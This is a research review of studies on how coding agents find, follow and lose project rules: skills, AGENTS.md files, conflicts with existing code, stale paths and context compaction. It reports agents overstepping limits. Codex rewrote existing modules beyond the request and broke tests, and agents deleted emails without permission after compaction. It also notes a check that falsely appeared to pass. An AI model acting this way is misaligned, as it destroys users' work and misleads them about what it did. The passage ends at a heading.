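Benchmark tasks may differ from developers' everyday work with agents. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (Gao and Chen, 2026) examines 557 real sessions that developers had contributed to a public dataset. Agents read, searched, edited or created documents 3,033 times in these sessions. Only one of these interactions involved a contributing guide. Instruction files such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md accounted for 35.4%, and working notes, such as plans that agents write for themselves, for another 25.1%.

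The count leaves out files that the harness loaded at the start, so the true exposure to instruction files is higher. The figure for contributing guides is harder to interpret because many of the developers were presumably working on their own projects, which often have no such guide, and Gao and Chen don't report how many of the repositories had one. No person checked how the documents were sorted into types, though a file named CONTRIBUTING.md is hard to misclassify.

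The agent dealt with at least one document in 56.7% of the sessions, and did so on its own initiative about 70% of the time, so agents don't avoid documentation altogether. But only 0.1% of these occasions fell in the last stage of the work, when the agent had stopped editing and was mostly using version control, and when a careful human contributor would check the submission rules. The division into stages is approximate, so the exact percentage should be treated as a rough estimate.

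Agents outside programming also leave many of their rules unread. In *CHI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of healthcare workflows, agents opened on average 29.3% of the handbook policies that a task required, over 6,750 trials. The true share may be higher, because some of those policies are entries in decision trees with opaque identifiers that seldom appear in an agent's actions. Across 30 combinations of model and harness, those that read more of the policies also completed more tasks, but this may only be because better models do more of both.

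### Opening a skill from its description

Skills allow a narrower test, because the model already knows from the description that the document exists and only has to open it.

Vercel, the company behind the web framework Next.js, published an early comparison in January 2026. *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* describes tests on Next.js features that were too new to be in the models' training data. The agent passed 53% of the tests without documentation. The pass rate was the same with a skill containing the documentation, which the agent never opened in 56% of cases. A line in AGENTS.md telling the agent to use the skill raised the opening rate to over 95% and the pass rate to 79%. With an index of the documentation in AGENTS.md, the agent passed 100% of the tests.

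The index behind the last result listed only file names, so the agent still had to open the files to read about a feature. Vercel's partial explanation, that the agent had no decision to make because the information was already there, is therefore not quite right. The index also came with an instruction to prefer the documentation to the model's own knowledge, which may explain much of the result. There were probably only 19 tests, since all the pass rates in the post are multiples of one nineteenth. The skill configuration scored 58% on one measure, against 63% without the skill. Vercel suggests that an unused skill may distract the agent, but with 19 tests the two scores differ by only one test.

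Later academic studies confirm that models often leave skills unopened, but the rates vary widely. *OpenSkillEval* (Ying, Ai et al., 2026) gave agents popular skills for making presentations, websites, posters, charts and reports. In a sample of 100 tasks per agent, the skill was opened about 48% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest models in the study, opened it in only about 20% of tasks. Explicitly telling agents to use the skill raised the average to 94%.

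*Skill-Use* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often eight models opened the relevant skill in two harnesses, Claude Code and Codex. The rates ranged from 32% to 97% of runs. GPT-5.5 opened the skill in 97% of runs in both harnesses. DeepSeek-V4-Pro opened it in 32% of runs in Claude Code and 65% in Codex, and GLM-5.1 in 32% and 71%. The two harnesses may differ because the model calls a special skill tool in Claude Code but reads the skill like any other file in Codex. Nobody has tested that explanation separately.

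Claude Opus 4.7 opened 97% of skills in Claude Code in that study, far more than Opus 4.6 in the other. The newer model may be better at this, but the tasks also differed. Han and colleagues selected skills with requirements that a model couldn't infer from the task, while a strong model can make a presentation without help. Opus 4.6 may have skipped the skills because it judged them unnecessary.

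Han and colleagues also put the full text of each skill into the initial instructions and compared the results in Codex. When a model had opened the skill by itself, it followed the procedure about as well as when the text was there from the start. The change mainly helped models that had often failed to open the skill, whose failures came mostly from not loading it.

Adding unrelated skills made the results worse, mostly between one skill and ten. When agents failed to use the right skill, they usually opened none and seldom chose the wrong one. This suggests that a project can't assume a skill will keep working once contributors install others. Training models to open skills more readily also has a drawback, since the models that used skills best in the study tended to open them for tasks where they didn't apply.

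An agent is much less likely to open every document it needs when a task depends on several. Lee, Lulla and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Skill Roulette* that an agent with a 60% chance of opening each of four skills, independently, will open all four in about 13% of runs. Their paper is a plan for 20,400 trials with newer models, Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and has no results yet. They intend to vary the skill's description, the number of skills and the wording of the task. In one experiment, they will vary where an instruction not to use skills appears (a code comment, a project document, AGENTS.md, the task or the system prompt), which should show how much its location matters. Most conditions have only ten repetitions, so two of them will have to differ by at least 40 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant.

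### Why agents do not search

One explanation is that nothing in the agents' context indicates that a rule exists. The experiments support this explanation if the cue names a specific document that the agent can open locally.

| Study | Document | Opened without an instruction | Opened when told to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | AI policy in the repository | 3.5% | Not reported |
| Vercel | Next.js skill | 44% | Over 95% |
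| Ying and colleagues | Skills for presentations, websites and similar work | About 48% | 94% |
| Dang and colleagues | Local file of rules | Not tested | 91.6% |
| Dang and colleagues | Guidelines on the web | Not tested | 12.6% (28.9% tried) |

A vaguer cue is much less effective. The reminder in RepoComplianceBench told agents that a policy existed but didn't say where, and Sonnet 4.6 disclosed its help no more often than before. Most of the recorded policy reads came only after the feedback message. "Comply with our AI policy" is therefore a weak line to put in AGENTS.md, and "read `AI_POLICY.md` before you start" is probably much better. However, the high rates in the table all come from instructions to read something at the beginning, and none of these studies tested whether an agent remembers to open a guide just before submitting.

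A model may also see the cue and judge that it can manage without the document. This fits the low rate for Opus 4.6 on presentations, and the runs with ten skills in which agents opened none. That judgement is often reasonable when the document offers technical help, but it works badly for a project's rules, because an agent can't tell from a working patch that the maintainers also wanted a changelog entry.

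Failed retrieval explains about a fifth of the runs that lacked policy text in SWE-CC's web condition. The agent tried and failed to fetch the text in 16.3% of all runs and never tried in 71.1%, which left 87.4% without it. Dang and colleagues trace the failed attempts to the harness's limit on output and to agents' mistakes in handling the response, such as errors with unusual characters. About a quarter of attempts succeeded in mini-SWE-agent, compared with more than half in OpenHands. Harness makers could fix much of this without changing the models, but about seven in ten runs would still have lacked the rules because the agent never tried to fetch them.

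The remaining explanation, from Yang and colleagues, is that training rewards only the finished task. Gao and Chen likewise observe that no benchmark rewards work on documentation, and SWE-bench scores an agent only by whether its code passes the tests. RepoComplianceBench and SWE-CC are beginning to change what benchmarks reward, but they are too recent to have shaped the models tested on them.

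Training of this kind would explain why agents don't search unprompted. It explains less well why the same models ignored an instruction to read a web page but followed almost the same instruction about a local file. A model that had learned to focus only on the patch should have skipped both. Perhaps models have learned that fetching pages tends to fail, since developers often train agents without network access, but none of the experiments examined this. The differences between models are also too large for one general cause to explain. With the same prompt in the same harness, GPT-5.6 Luna tried to fetch the guidelines in 75.6% of runs and Kimi K2.5 in 3.6%, so some developers' training already makes models more likely to look for rules than others' does.

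To test the training explanation directly, researchers could train two copies of the same model, reward only one for following project rules, and then count how often each opens the contributing guide.

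## Experiments on what a loaded instruction file changes

Agents seldom look for rules, so developers usually put the rules in a file that the harness loads in every session. Researchers have tested the effect of this by running agents on the same tasks with and without an instruction file, or with different versions of one. The files have little effect on whether an agent fixes a bug, but they can greatly change how it goes about the task, even when the instructions are wrong.

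### Task success and cost

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) compared success rates with and without instruction files for four pairings of harness and model. The well-known projects in SWE-bench had no instruction files, so the researchers built CtxBench, a benchmark of 138 bug fixes and new features from 12 less popular Python projects whose maintainers had written one. On CtxBench, each agent worked with no file, with the maintainers' file, and with a file that it had generated using its vendor's recommended command, such as `/init`. On the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench, the researchers could compare only generated files with no file.

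Neither kind of file changed the success rate by more than chance could explain. On average, generated files lowered it by 0.5 percentage points on SWE-bench Lite and by 2 points on CtxBench, while the maintainers' files raised it by 2.4 points. *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (2026) overstates these results by describing them as a general reduction in success. The maintainers' files did significantly better than the generated ones, so a file's content probably matters somewhat.

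The files did make the work more expensive. The table gives the average cost of a CtxBench task in US dollars.

| Agent | No file | Generated file | Maintainers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | 1.15 | 1.33 | 1.30 |
| Codex with GPT-5.2 | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Codex with GPT-5.1 mini | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B-Coder | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

On average across the four agents, a generated file raised the cost by 23% and a file written by maintainers raised it by 19%. GPT-5.2 had by far the largest increase, but its costs were also the most uncertain.

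Gloaguen and colleagues attribute the extra cost mainly to agents following the files' instructions. With a file, agents ran more tests, read and searched more files, and took three or four more steps per CtxBench task. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. Projects whose files mention uv are usually the ones that need it, so the file can't account for the whole gap.

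Overviews of the codebase were less useful. Eight of the 12 maintainers' files had one, but agents with a file didn't reach the relevant code in noticeably fewer steps. GPT-5.1 mini took significantly more steps when it had a file. It ran several commands to find the file and then read it, sometimes more than once, although the harness had already put the text in its context.

Other results on efficiency are more favourable. In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Codex 124 small tasks from 10 projects, each based on a merged pull request of at most 100 changed lines. With the project's AGENTS.md in place, the median running time fell from 98.6 to 70.3 seconds (28.6%), and the median number of output tokens fell by 16.6%. The median total, which includes tokens the model reads, stayed about the same. They didn't test whether the code worked and only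 inspected 50 results to check that the agent had made a real attempt, so some of the faster runs may have been less thorough.

Lulla and colleagues suspect that the files let the agent explore less, but Gloaguen and colleagues looked for this effect and didn't find it. They may disagree partly because of which files were tested, since the Codex study used only files that covered the project's conventions, structure and purpose.

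In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) also varied how the text reached the agent. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 worked on 15 tasks from three Python projects, and Codex with GPT-5.5 worked on the same tasks and two more. In each run, the agent had no project instructions, the full AGENTS.md in its prompt, or a hint to consult a folder of topic files that it could open when needed. Three repeats of each combination gave 288 usable runs.

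| Agent | No instructions | AGENTS.md in the prompt | Topic files to open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53.3% solved | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| Codex | 58.8% solved | 56.9% | 52.9% |

These differences are well within what chance could produce, but the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. In Khatri's simulation, an experiment with 17 tasks detects a difference of 30 percentage points only 57% of the time, and detecting a difference of 10 points reliably would take at least 120 tasks.

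The failed runs partly explain why the files didn't help. Khatri examined failures in which the code failed only a few tests. In a task from Firebase's Python library, the agent had to refresh login tokens before they expired, but it wrote code that retried after a failure instead. The other near misses were similar errors of design or wiring, and none happened because the agent lacked a fact that an AGENTS.md would normally contain. When Khatri reran two of these tasks with both agents, the project's real AGENTS.md didn't raise the pass rate in either task.

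Khatri proposes that the earlier studies disagreed because one used Codex and the other Claude models, and different tasks are hard for each. This explanation can't be right as it stands, because Gloaguen and colleagues tested both. The evidence on task success is still mixed, and *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) also mentions an evaluation in which rules files helped.

### What a passing test leaves out

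Many rules have nothing to do with whether the code works. In the payments repository, an agent can fix the refund code perfectly but also rotate an API key without telling the security channel. A benchmark that runs only the project's tests would count that session as a success. It would also give a pull request the same score with or without the required disclosure. A rule can also be valuable because it prevents a rare but serious mistake, and a few hundred bug fixes may never include a situation where an agent could make that mistake.

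One of Khatri's projects shows a rule working without any change in the success rate. The AGENTS.md of opshin, a compiler for a specialised programming language, warns that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Without this warning, Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per run. With the file in its prompt, it did so 2.44 times, and the average run took 2,066 seconds instead of 2,689. When it could open the same text from a folder, it ran the suite 1.67 times on average. These results fit the warning's purpose, but they cover only a handful of tasks, and Khatri found the pattern while searching for explanations after the main analysis, so the comparison needs repeating.

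Higher cost is ambiguous for the same reason. A maintainer who writes "run the linter and the tests before you commit" wants the agent to spend that time. In CtxBench, the maintainers' files raised cost by 19%, a figure that combines work the maintainers asked for with detours they would have preferred to avoid.

A better measure of a rule is whether agents follow it. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, tried to measure this in real projects. They matched 621 versions of instruction files from 268 repositories with 6,541 commits that agents had made under those versions. For each instruction that should leave a trace in a commit, a language model wrote a small program to check whether agents had followed it. The study excludes instructions that leave no such trace, such as an order to run the linter.

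Voria and colleagues conclude that agents follow the instructions more often than not, with a sharp split between instructions they follow consistently and those they never follow. Small samples probably explain some of that split. Half of the instructions applied to three commits or fewer, and about a quarter applied to only one, so their scores could only be 0% or 100%. The study also has no comparison without the file, so an agent that names functions in the language's usual style may be counted as following a naming rule it didn't need.

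### Length, position and other features of the file

McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, avoided this problem by using a rule that no agent would follow by accident. The rule, a line in CLAUDE.md, required the agent to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment `// @tracked`. Without the file, agents wrote 1,669 functions and never added the comment, so any marked function in the other sessions was a response to the rule.

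McMillan ran 1,650 Claude Code sessions on two TypeScript projects, mostly with Sonnet 4.6. Heّ varied four features of the instruction files and counted how many functions had the marker. The table shows the results for Sonnet 4.6 on the main project.

| Feature | Versions tested | Functions with the marker |
|---|---|---|
| Length of CLAUDE.md | 25, 100, 250 and 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
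| Position of the rule in a 250-line file | Top, a quarter of the way down, middle, three quarters down, bottom | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| Number of files | CLAUDE.md alone; with an AGENTS.md; with an AGENTS.md and two more files in subfolders | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| A contradicting rule in AGENTS.md | Absent, present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

None of the four features made a statistically detectable difference. The data favour "no effect" by about ten to one for length and about nineteen to one for contradiction. For position and the number of files, the data are inconclusive, and an effect of up to about 6 percentage points remains possible.

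These results don't support Anthropic's 200-line limit, or the limit of about 300 lines in another guide that McMillan quotes, as a way to improve compliance. The agent followed the rule no less often in a 500-line file than in a 25-line one. But the experiment tested only one very simple rule, placed among ordinary project information. Agents could still comply less often when a long file is full of demanding rules that compete for attention, or when a file runs to several thousand lines.

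The contradiction was also mild. AGENTS.md, which CLAUDE.md imported, prohibited comments inside functions except for documentation, but it didn't mention the marker. Perhaps the model treated the more specific rule as an exception. Directly contradictory rules about the same thing might have a different effect.

Agents left out the marker in about a third of functions even though the rule was in their context from the start. Omissions became more common as a session went on, with the odds of a marker falling by 5.6% on average with each additional function. At that rate, an agent that starts out including the marker 70% of the time would include it about 57% of the time ten functions later.

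The decline was uneven. In runs with any omission, the first typically came at the fourth function. Agents building an analytics page marked 98% of the functions in component files (the building blocks of the interface) at the beginning of the session but 14% near the end, while agents adding a login system showed no overall decline. McMillan noticed the pattern only after collecting the data and treats it as provisional. The kind of task also mattered more than any feature of the file. Agents marked 71% of functions when they built the analytics page but only 45% when they reorganised an existing sidebar.

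If the decline holds up, loading a file at launch doesn't reliably keep an agent following rules that apply to every function in a long session. McMillan suggests using hooks to repeat the rule during the work and linters to check the result, but didn't test either.

### When the file contradicts the code

The instruction files in these experiments were mostly correct. Real instruction files are sometimes out of date, as the surveys of stale references found. Code can also contradict a file because the team has decided to change its practice but hasn't yet rewritten the old modules. In both cases, the agent receives conflicting accounts of how the project does things.

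Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, were the first to show whether agents follow a project's written standard or its existing code when the two conflict. They wrote a project whose code broke some of the rules in its standard, `STYLE.md`. For instance, the standard might require amounts of money in whole cents, while the code used decimal fractions, which can introduce rounding errors. In all 39 trials, the agents followed the standard wherever the two conflicted.

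To check whether the models had simply preferred good practice, Mohammadi and colleagues reversed the arrangement, so that the standard required the worse practice and the code showed the better one. The agents still followed the standard, writing fractional amounts of money next to modules that used whole cents.

They then compared three conditions, with ten trials in each. Agents chose the better practice in 100% of decisions when the standard agreed with the good code, 33% when there was no standard, and 0% when the standard required the worse practice. On these tasks, a wrong standard was worse than none because it stopped the agents from learning anything from the code.

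Xu and Wu tested the same kind of conflict with files that the harness loads automatically. They built 40 small Python projects, each with a working test suite and a request for a new feature. Adding the feature required four or five choices between the convention used consistently in the existing code and the one specified in the instruction file. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol each worked on every project twice under each of two conditions, for 320 runs in total.

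One of the conflicts concerned status messages. The `print()` function writes a message straight to the screen, while Python's `logging` library lets a team sort messages by severity and store them. A session with Claude Code went roughly like this:

1. The harness loaded CLAUDE.md, which contained the line "Report warnings and status messages with print()".
2. The model received the feature request, which described what the program should do and didn't mention conventions.
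3. The model opened the existing modules and saw that they used `logging`.
4. It wrote the new code with `print()`.
5. In its final reply, it reported that the existing code used `logging` although CLAUDE.md called for `print()`.

So the agent had found the conflict and followed the file. Claude Code named a conflict in 79 of its 80 runs in this condition, and in those runs it still followed the file in 86.2% of its choices. Codex followed the file more often, in 93.9% of its choices, but mentioned a conflict in only 2 of 80 runs. Across both agents, 90.1% of choices matched the file, 4.2% matched the code, and the rest matched neither.

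In 20 of its 80 runs, Codex also rewrote existing code to match the instruction file, removing a median of 198 lines from nine files. In a project called kanbanlite, it replaced a fixed list of named values, `Column`, with plain text constants, and the project's original tests failed because they couldn't import `Column`. Original tests failed in 17 of the 20 runs with rewrites. Xu and Wu restored those tests before running them, so the failures would include cases where Codex had updated the tests along with the code. Even in those cases, any other program that relied on the old code would have broken.

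In the other condition, Xu and Wu added one sentence to the user's own instruction file. It told the agent to follow the existing code wherever it conflicted with the documentation, and to list each conflict in its final reply. With this sentence, 91.4% of the choices matched the code. Codex stopped rewriting existing modules, both agents reported conflicts in every run, and the test pass rate rose from 89.4% to 100%. In the logging example, Claude Code now wrote `logging` and listed the lines in CLAUDE.md that no longer matched the code.

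### Why the file prevails

Xu and Wu attribute the result to the instruction hierarchy, since the model receives the file as an instruction and the code only as tool output. The added sentence can reverse the result because it is also an instruction.

The results fit this explanation but don't rule out others. The two conditions differed only in that sentence, and an explicit rule for resolving conflicts would probably work whatever caused the original behaviour. The wording may have contributed to that behaviour, since "Use `print()`" is a command, while a line of code only shows what somebody once did. A model may also infer that instruction files describe how new code *should* look and that the older modules haven't been updated yet.

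Two findings suggest the route is at most part of the reason. Claude Code followed the file in fewer than half of its choices about how to store money and handle configuration, although those rules reached it by the same route as the others. Perhaps it treated mistakes there as more serious. The standard Mohammadi and colleagues used was an ordinary file in the workspace. If the agents had to open it, it reached them as tool output, just like the code, yet they still followed the standard every time. However, the tasks appear to have told the agents to reread the standard, so they may have treated it as having the user's authority. Mohammadi and colleagues leave the cause open.

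A direct test would keep the words the same and change only how they reach the model. Researchers could put the `print()` rule in CLAUDE.md in some runs and in a document that the model opens by itself in others, or they could paste the existing code into the user's message. If the hierarchy is the main cause, the file's advantage should shrink when the rule and the code reach the model the same way.

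A more practical problem is that the sentence can lead an agent to copy code that a team is trying to replace. Suppose a team discovers that storing money as decimal fractions causes rounding errors. It writes "Store all amounts in whole cents" in CLAUDE.md and plans to convert the old modules later. An agent with the added sentence would see that the existing code uses fractions and write more of them. Putting the sentence in a global file, as Xu and Wu recommend, applies it to every project, including those whose maintainers are trying to change how the code is written.

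Xu and Wu's experiment couldn't reveal this harm because it counted the instruction file as outdated in all 40 projects. An agent can't tell from a conflict between `print()` and `logging` which came later. The experiment used each pair of conventions in both directions, so some projects had code that used `print()` and a file that called for `logging`. A repository looks the same when its team has recently decided to modernise, but the experiment still counted following the code as the right answer.

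Maintainers can make a rule less ambiguous by stating how it relates to the existing code, as in "Older modules still use fractions; write new code in whole cents." Nobody has tested whether an agent would follow such a line when the user has told it to prefer the existing code in general. Asking the agent to list disagreements between the rules and the code carries less risk than telling it to prefer the code. The request would help most with Codex, which almost never mentioned a conflict unprompted, and it lets the team correct whichever is wrong, the rule or the code.

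### Outdated commands and paths

A convention can be out of date without anything going visibly wrong, since both `print()` and `logging` work. An outdated path is different because the agent finds nothing there. Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, studied three real examples, each of which had survived at least two later edits of its file:

- In pyflow, a tool for analysing Python programs, AGENTS.md gave the test command `pytest tests/ifds`, although the maintainers had moved those tests to another folder.
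- In cog, a tool for packaging machine-learning models, the instruction files named the wrong file for a piece of code that had moved.
- In aghub, a project in the Rust language, CLAUDE.md gave steps for adding a component in a folder that no longer existed. Another instruction file in the same repository already had the correct location.

The researchers created 22 tasks by introducing bugs that the projects' own tests could catch. Claude Code attempted each task with the outdated line, with the line corrected, and with the line removed. The 732 runs used two models, Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. The prompt contained only the bug report, so the harness loaded the instruction files as it normally does.

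| Outdated line | Runs that used the old path: outdated / corrected / removed | Sonnet's typical number of tool calls: outdated / corrected / removed |
|---|---|---|
| Test command (pyflow) | 78 of 80 / 0 of 80 / 1 of 80 | 7.8 / 5.8 / 7.8 |
| Code location (cog) | 0 of 84 / 0 of 84 / 0 of 84 | 5.3 / 5.5 / 5.3 |
| Procedure (aghub) | 55 of 80 / 0 of 80 / 20 of 80 | 7.9 / 6.8 / 7.8 |

The agents fixed the bug in nearly every run, whichever version of the line they had. The clearest difference was that Sonnet made about two more tool calls per run, a third more, with the outdated test command than with the corrected one. That result is tentative because it isn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Haiku's runs varied too much to show any difference.

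Whether an outdated line had any effect depended on the task. Every bug fix ends with running the tests, so the agents almost always used the test command. They used aghub's old folder in nearly every run when the bug report was vague, and less often when it named the faulty function. None of the tasks in cog required the file that the outdated line mentioned, and no agent looked for it.

Besides wasting calls, the outdated test command could appear to succeed without running any tests. The old folder didn't exist, so the command exited with an error. But the agents had piped its output through `tail` to shorten it, so the shell reported success. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the outdated command, the first check of the finished fix tested nothing. Sonnet went on to run the right tests, but a less careful agent could have stopped there and told the user that everything passed.

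The agents recovered in 130 of the 133 runs in which they used an old path, typically within two calls. Only 21 of the 133 final replies mentioned the mismatch, and none suggested correcting the file. No agent edited an instruction file in any of the 732 runs. The task was to fix a bug, so leaving the documentation alone was arguably correct. Mehtiyev and colleagues didn't test whether agents would report or repair outdated lines if prompted to.

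The cause is also hard to spot in a session log. The agents referred to the instruction file before first using the old path in only 2 of the 133 runs. A maintainer reading the log would see an agent trying a folder that doesn't exist, but no sign that the path came from the project's own CLAUDE.md.

This harm is much smaller than in the experiment by Xu and Wu, mainly because an agent that follows a wrong path finds the folder missing, searches for the right one and carries on. Writing `print()` in a project that uses `logging` produces no such error, so the wrong choice stays in the finished code. Xu and Wu also designed every task around several conflicts, while Mehtiyev and colleagues took single lines from real projects, which probably gives a better idea of ordinary work.

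The two studies also lead to slightly different advice on deleting old lines. Mohammadi and colleagues recommend deleting an outdated standard rather than leaving it, and their figures of 33% and 0% support that for conventions. But with a test command, Sonnet needed as many calls without the line as with the wrong one, because it had to work out how to run the tests. In aghub, some agents guessed the old folder even after the researchers had removed every mention of it. A corrected line gave the best result in both studies, but someone has to know what the correct line is.

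### What this means for loading rules

Loading a rule at launch ensures that the agent finds it, but the rest of the file is loaded too, in every session. Evidence from CtxBench suggests that the main burden is the extra work the instructions prompt, and that the length of the text matters less. For example, a line that tells agents to run the full test suite adds far more work than reading the line does. When maintainers decide what to load, they should therefore consider what each line will make an agent do in sessions where it isn't needed. A slow check that matters only for payments code could go in a path-scoped rule, so that people working on other code don't have to wait for it.

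An error in a file that loads at launch reaches every session too. If an outdated test command causes two extra calls each time, a team that runs 500 sessions a month makes 1,000 calls that a one-line edit would have prevented. The extra calls recur because each agent starts with a fresh context and the same file. Wrong conventions are worse because each session can add more code in the old style. A later agent that looks to the code for guidance will then find that part of it now matches the file.

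Loading instructions on demand limits an error to the sessions that touch the relevant files, but the instructions may load late or not at all. For the file that loads in every session, Mehtiyev and colleagues suggest that harnesses could check for missing paths whenever they load it, although nobody has tested this. Someone who knows the project still has to look for outdated conventions. If time is limited, the command that runs the tests is the best thing to check first, because almost every session uses it.

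## Experiments on rules given in conversation

When a rule exists only in the chat, the harness has no file to reload it from. After compaction, the rule survives only if the harness keeps the user's message or the summary includes the rule.

### How compaction works

Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, describe much the same procedure in Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and OpenCode:

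1. The conversation grows with every message, reply and tool output until it passes a threshold, for example 95% of the most text the model can take in at once.
2. The harness sends the conversation to a model with a fixed prompt that asks for a summary.
3. The harness replaces the conversation with the summary, and the agent carries on from there.
4. When the context fills up again, the model summarises the first summary along with everything that came after it.

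The harness usually keeps the full transcript on disk, but the model no longer receives it, so if one summary omits a rule, the next will omit it too unless somebody has restated it. Going back to the transcript each time would be slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that with Claude Fable 5, condensing 800,000 tokens of history into 100,000 would take about 26 minutes and cost $13 for a single request.

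The model also has to write the summary before the user makes the next request. While an agent is only listing unused files, a ban on deleting them doesn't affect its next step, so a summary can leave out the ban and still contain everything the agent needs to continue that task.

### What the harness restores

Anthropic's *Explore the context window* describes what happens to each kind of instruction in Claude Code. The table is based on a May 2026 copy of that document.

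| Where the rule is | After compaction |
|---|---|
| System prompt | Unchanged |
| CLAUDE.md at the project root; rules without a `paths` field | Claude Code reads them again from disk |
| Auto memory | Claude Code reads it again from disk |
| CLAUDE.md in a subfolder; path-scoped rules | Missing until the agent next works on a matching file |
| A skill the agent has opened | Claude Code puts it back, up to 5,000 tokens per skill and 25,000 in total, and drops the oldest first |
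| A skill the agent hasn't opened | Its description is no longer in the context |
| The conversation | Only what the summary includes |

The summary is supposed to keep the user's requests and intent, technical concepts, the files involved, errors and their fixes, pending tasks and current work. A prohibition could count as part of the user's intent, but it has no heading of its own. If the summary drops a rule, the user can't tell, because the terminal shows only a message that compaction has happened.

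A rule that the model found on its own can also be lost in compaction. According to Anthropic's November version of the page, Claude Code then re-reads up to five of the files the agent has read or edited, starting with the most recently modified. If the agent opened CONTRIBUTING.md early on and has been editing code since, Claude Code probably won't re-read it.

Codex treats the user's own words differently. Bolin explains that Codex originally used a summary as the new input, but now calls an OpenAI service that returns an encrypted item. OpenAI says people aren't meant to be able to read this item, so a user can't check whether it contains a particular rule. However, OpenAI's documentation, as quoted in the forum thread *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, says the service keeps all earlier user messages verbatim and replaces only the model's replies, reasoning, tool calls and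 tool results. In OpenAI's published sample output, the user's request appears in plain text beside the encrypted item. By this account, a rule typed by the user survives in Codex word for word, but the text of a guide that the model opened does not.

When Codex runs another company's model, it writes an ordinary summary. *reverse engineering / codex cli / context compaction*, an independent reading of its source code, finds that it also keeps the initial context and the user's newest messages, up to 20,000 tokens. A rule given at the start of a session can fall outside that limit if the user later pastes in long logs. AGENTS.md should remain in the context in both cases, because Codex inserts it as a user message before the first request.

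OpenCode can also clear old tool results without summarising the conversation. A rule that reached the model as tool output can therefore disappear before any rule the user typed does.

### One rule through a compaction

Suppose a user starts Claude Code in an old project and types, "Find the files we no longer use, and don't delete anything until I say so." The agent lists 40 files and deletes none of them. The search has filled the context, so the harness compacts it into a summary. The summary records that the user wants to clean up unused files, that the agent has found 40 and that removing them is the next step, but it omits the instruction to wait. The user doesn't notice the omission and types "continue", and the agent deletes the files.

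Suppose the user had also put the sentence in the CLAUDE.md at the project's root. The summary would be the same, but after compaction Claude Code reads the file from disk and adds the rule to the context alongside the summary. When the user types "continue", the agent has a reason to ask for permission first.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran nearly the same experiment with email, prompted by a real incident. They asked an agent based on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to suggest emails to delete, and told it "don't act until I tell you to". The harness compacted the context once it exceeded 100,000 tokens, and the agent then received a scripted message telling it to continue. The agent never deleted an email before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30 of them.

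The summary kept the instruction in 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the 75 where the instruction was missing (37%).

Wang and colleagues then repeated the test with the same summaries but restated the rule in the first message after compaction. The number of sessions with unauthorised deletions fell from 30 to 13. This is the closest they came to testing a saved copy, and it shows that restoring the rule to the context isn't always enough. In one session they describe, the summary had changed the task from *suggesting* deletions to deleting promotional emails. An agent with that summary might take "continue" as the permission it needed to delete them.

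A saved copy of the ban also helps after the user gives permission to delete. If a later compaction drops the permission but the file still contains the ban, the agent asks again, which takes the user a few seconds. If compaction instead drops the ban and keeps the plan to delete, the user loses the files.

### How often a summary keeps a rule

Wang and colleagues call such an instruction a *side constraint*. They define it as a user requirement or preference that governs how the system does a task and continues to apply to later steps. Removing it changes which behaviour is acceptable but not the goal.

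To measure how many side constraints survive compaction, they wrote 15 and inserted each into 50 histories of about 100,000 tokens. This gave 750 cases for each compaction method in each of three settings (chat, tool use and online research). A second model judged whether each compacted text still contained its constraint, and on average 17% did.

Results varied widely around the average. GPT-5.4-mini, tested on longer histories, kept between 6.7% and 98% of the constraints, depending on the setting. The chat histories were also artificial. Each joined about 128 separate conversations on related topics, with the constraint in the first message. A model could reasonably treat an instruction from so long ago as expired, although the inserted sentence said the constraint applied for the rest of the session.

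The researchers also used 126 constraints that people had written in GitHub issues, with the logs of coding agents that had worked on those issues. No method kept more than 28.6% of these constraints.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) found much better retention in real work. The researchers extracted 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction in 44 Claude Code sessions. The next summary preserved 81% of them, or 75.5% according to a stricter second judge.

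Summaries dropped some kinds of constraints far more often than others. They dropped 6.2% of constraints that specified a feature to build, but 35.9% of instructions on how to work, such as pausing for review between phases, and 36.8% of limits on what to change or do, such as leaving a module alone. The figure for working instructions is imprecise because it is based on 39 constraints, but the second judge found the same pattern. Wang and colleagues also found that constraints on how to reach an answer survived least often.

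Part of the gap between 17% and 81% comes from the studies' different definitions of a constraint. More than a third of the constraints in the real sessions described features, which Wang and colleagues would mostly treat as part of the task. But the real summaries still kept nearly two thirds of the other two types, so the definition can't explain the whole gap. Wang and colleagues also tested mostly small, open models and inserted constraints that often had little to do with the surrounding text, so the real sessions are probably the better guide for someone using a current coding agent. Even in those sessions, the summaries lost about a third of constraints like "leave this module alone", which is still a high rate.

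### What agents do when the rule is gone

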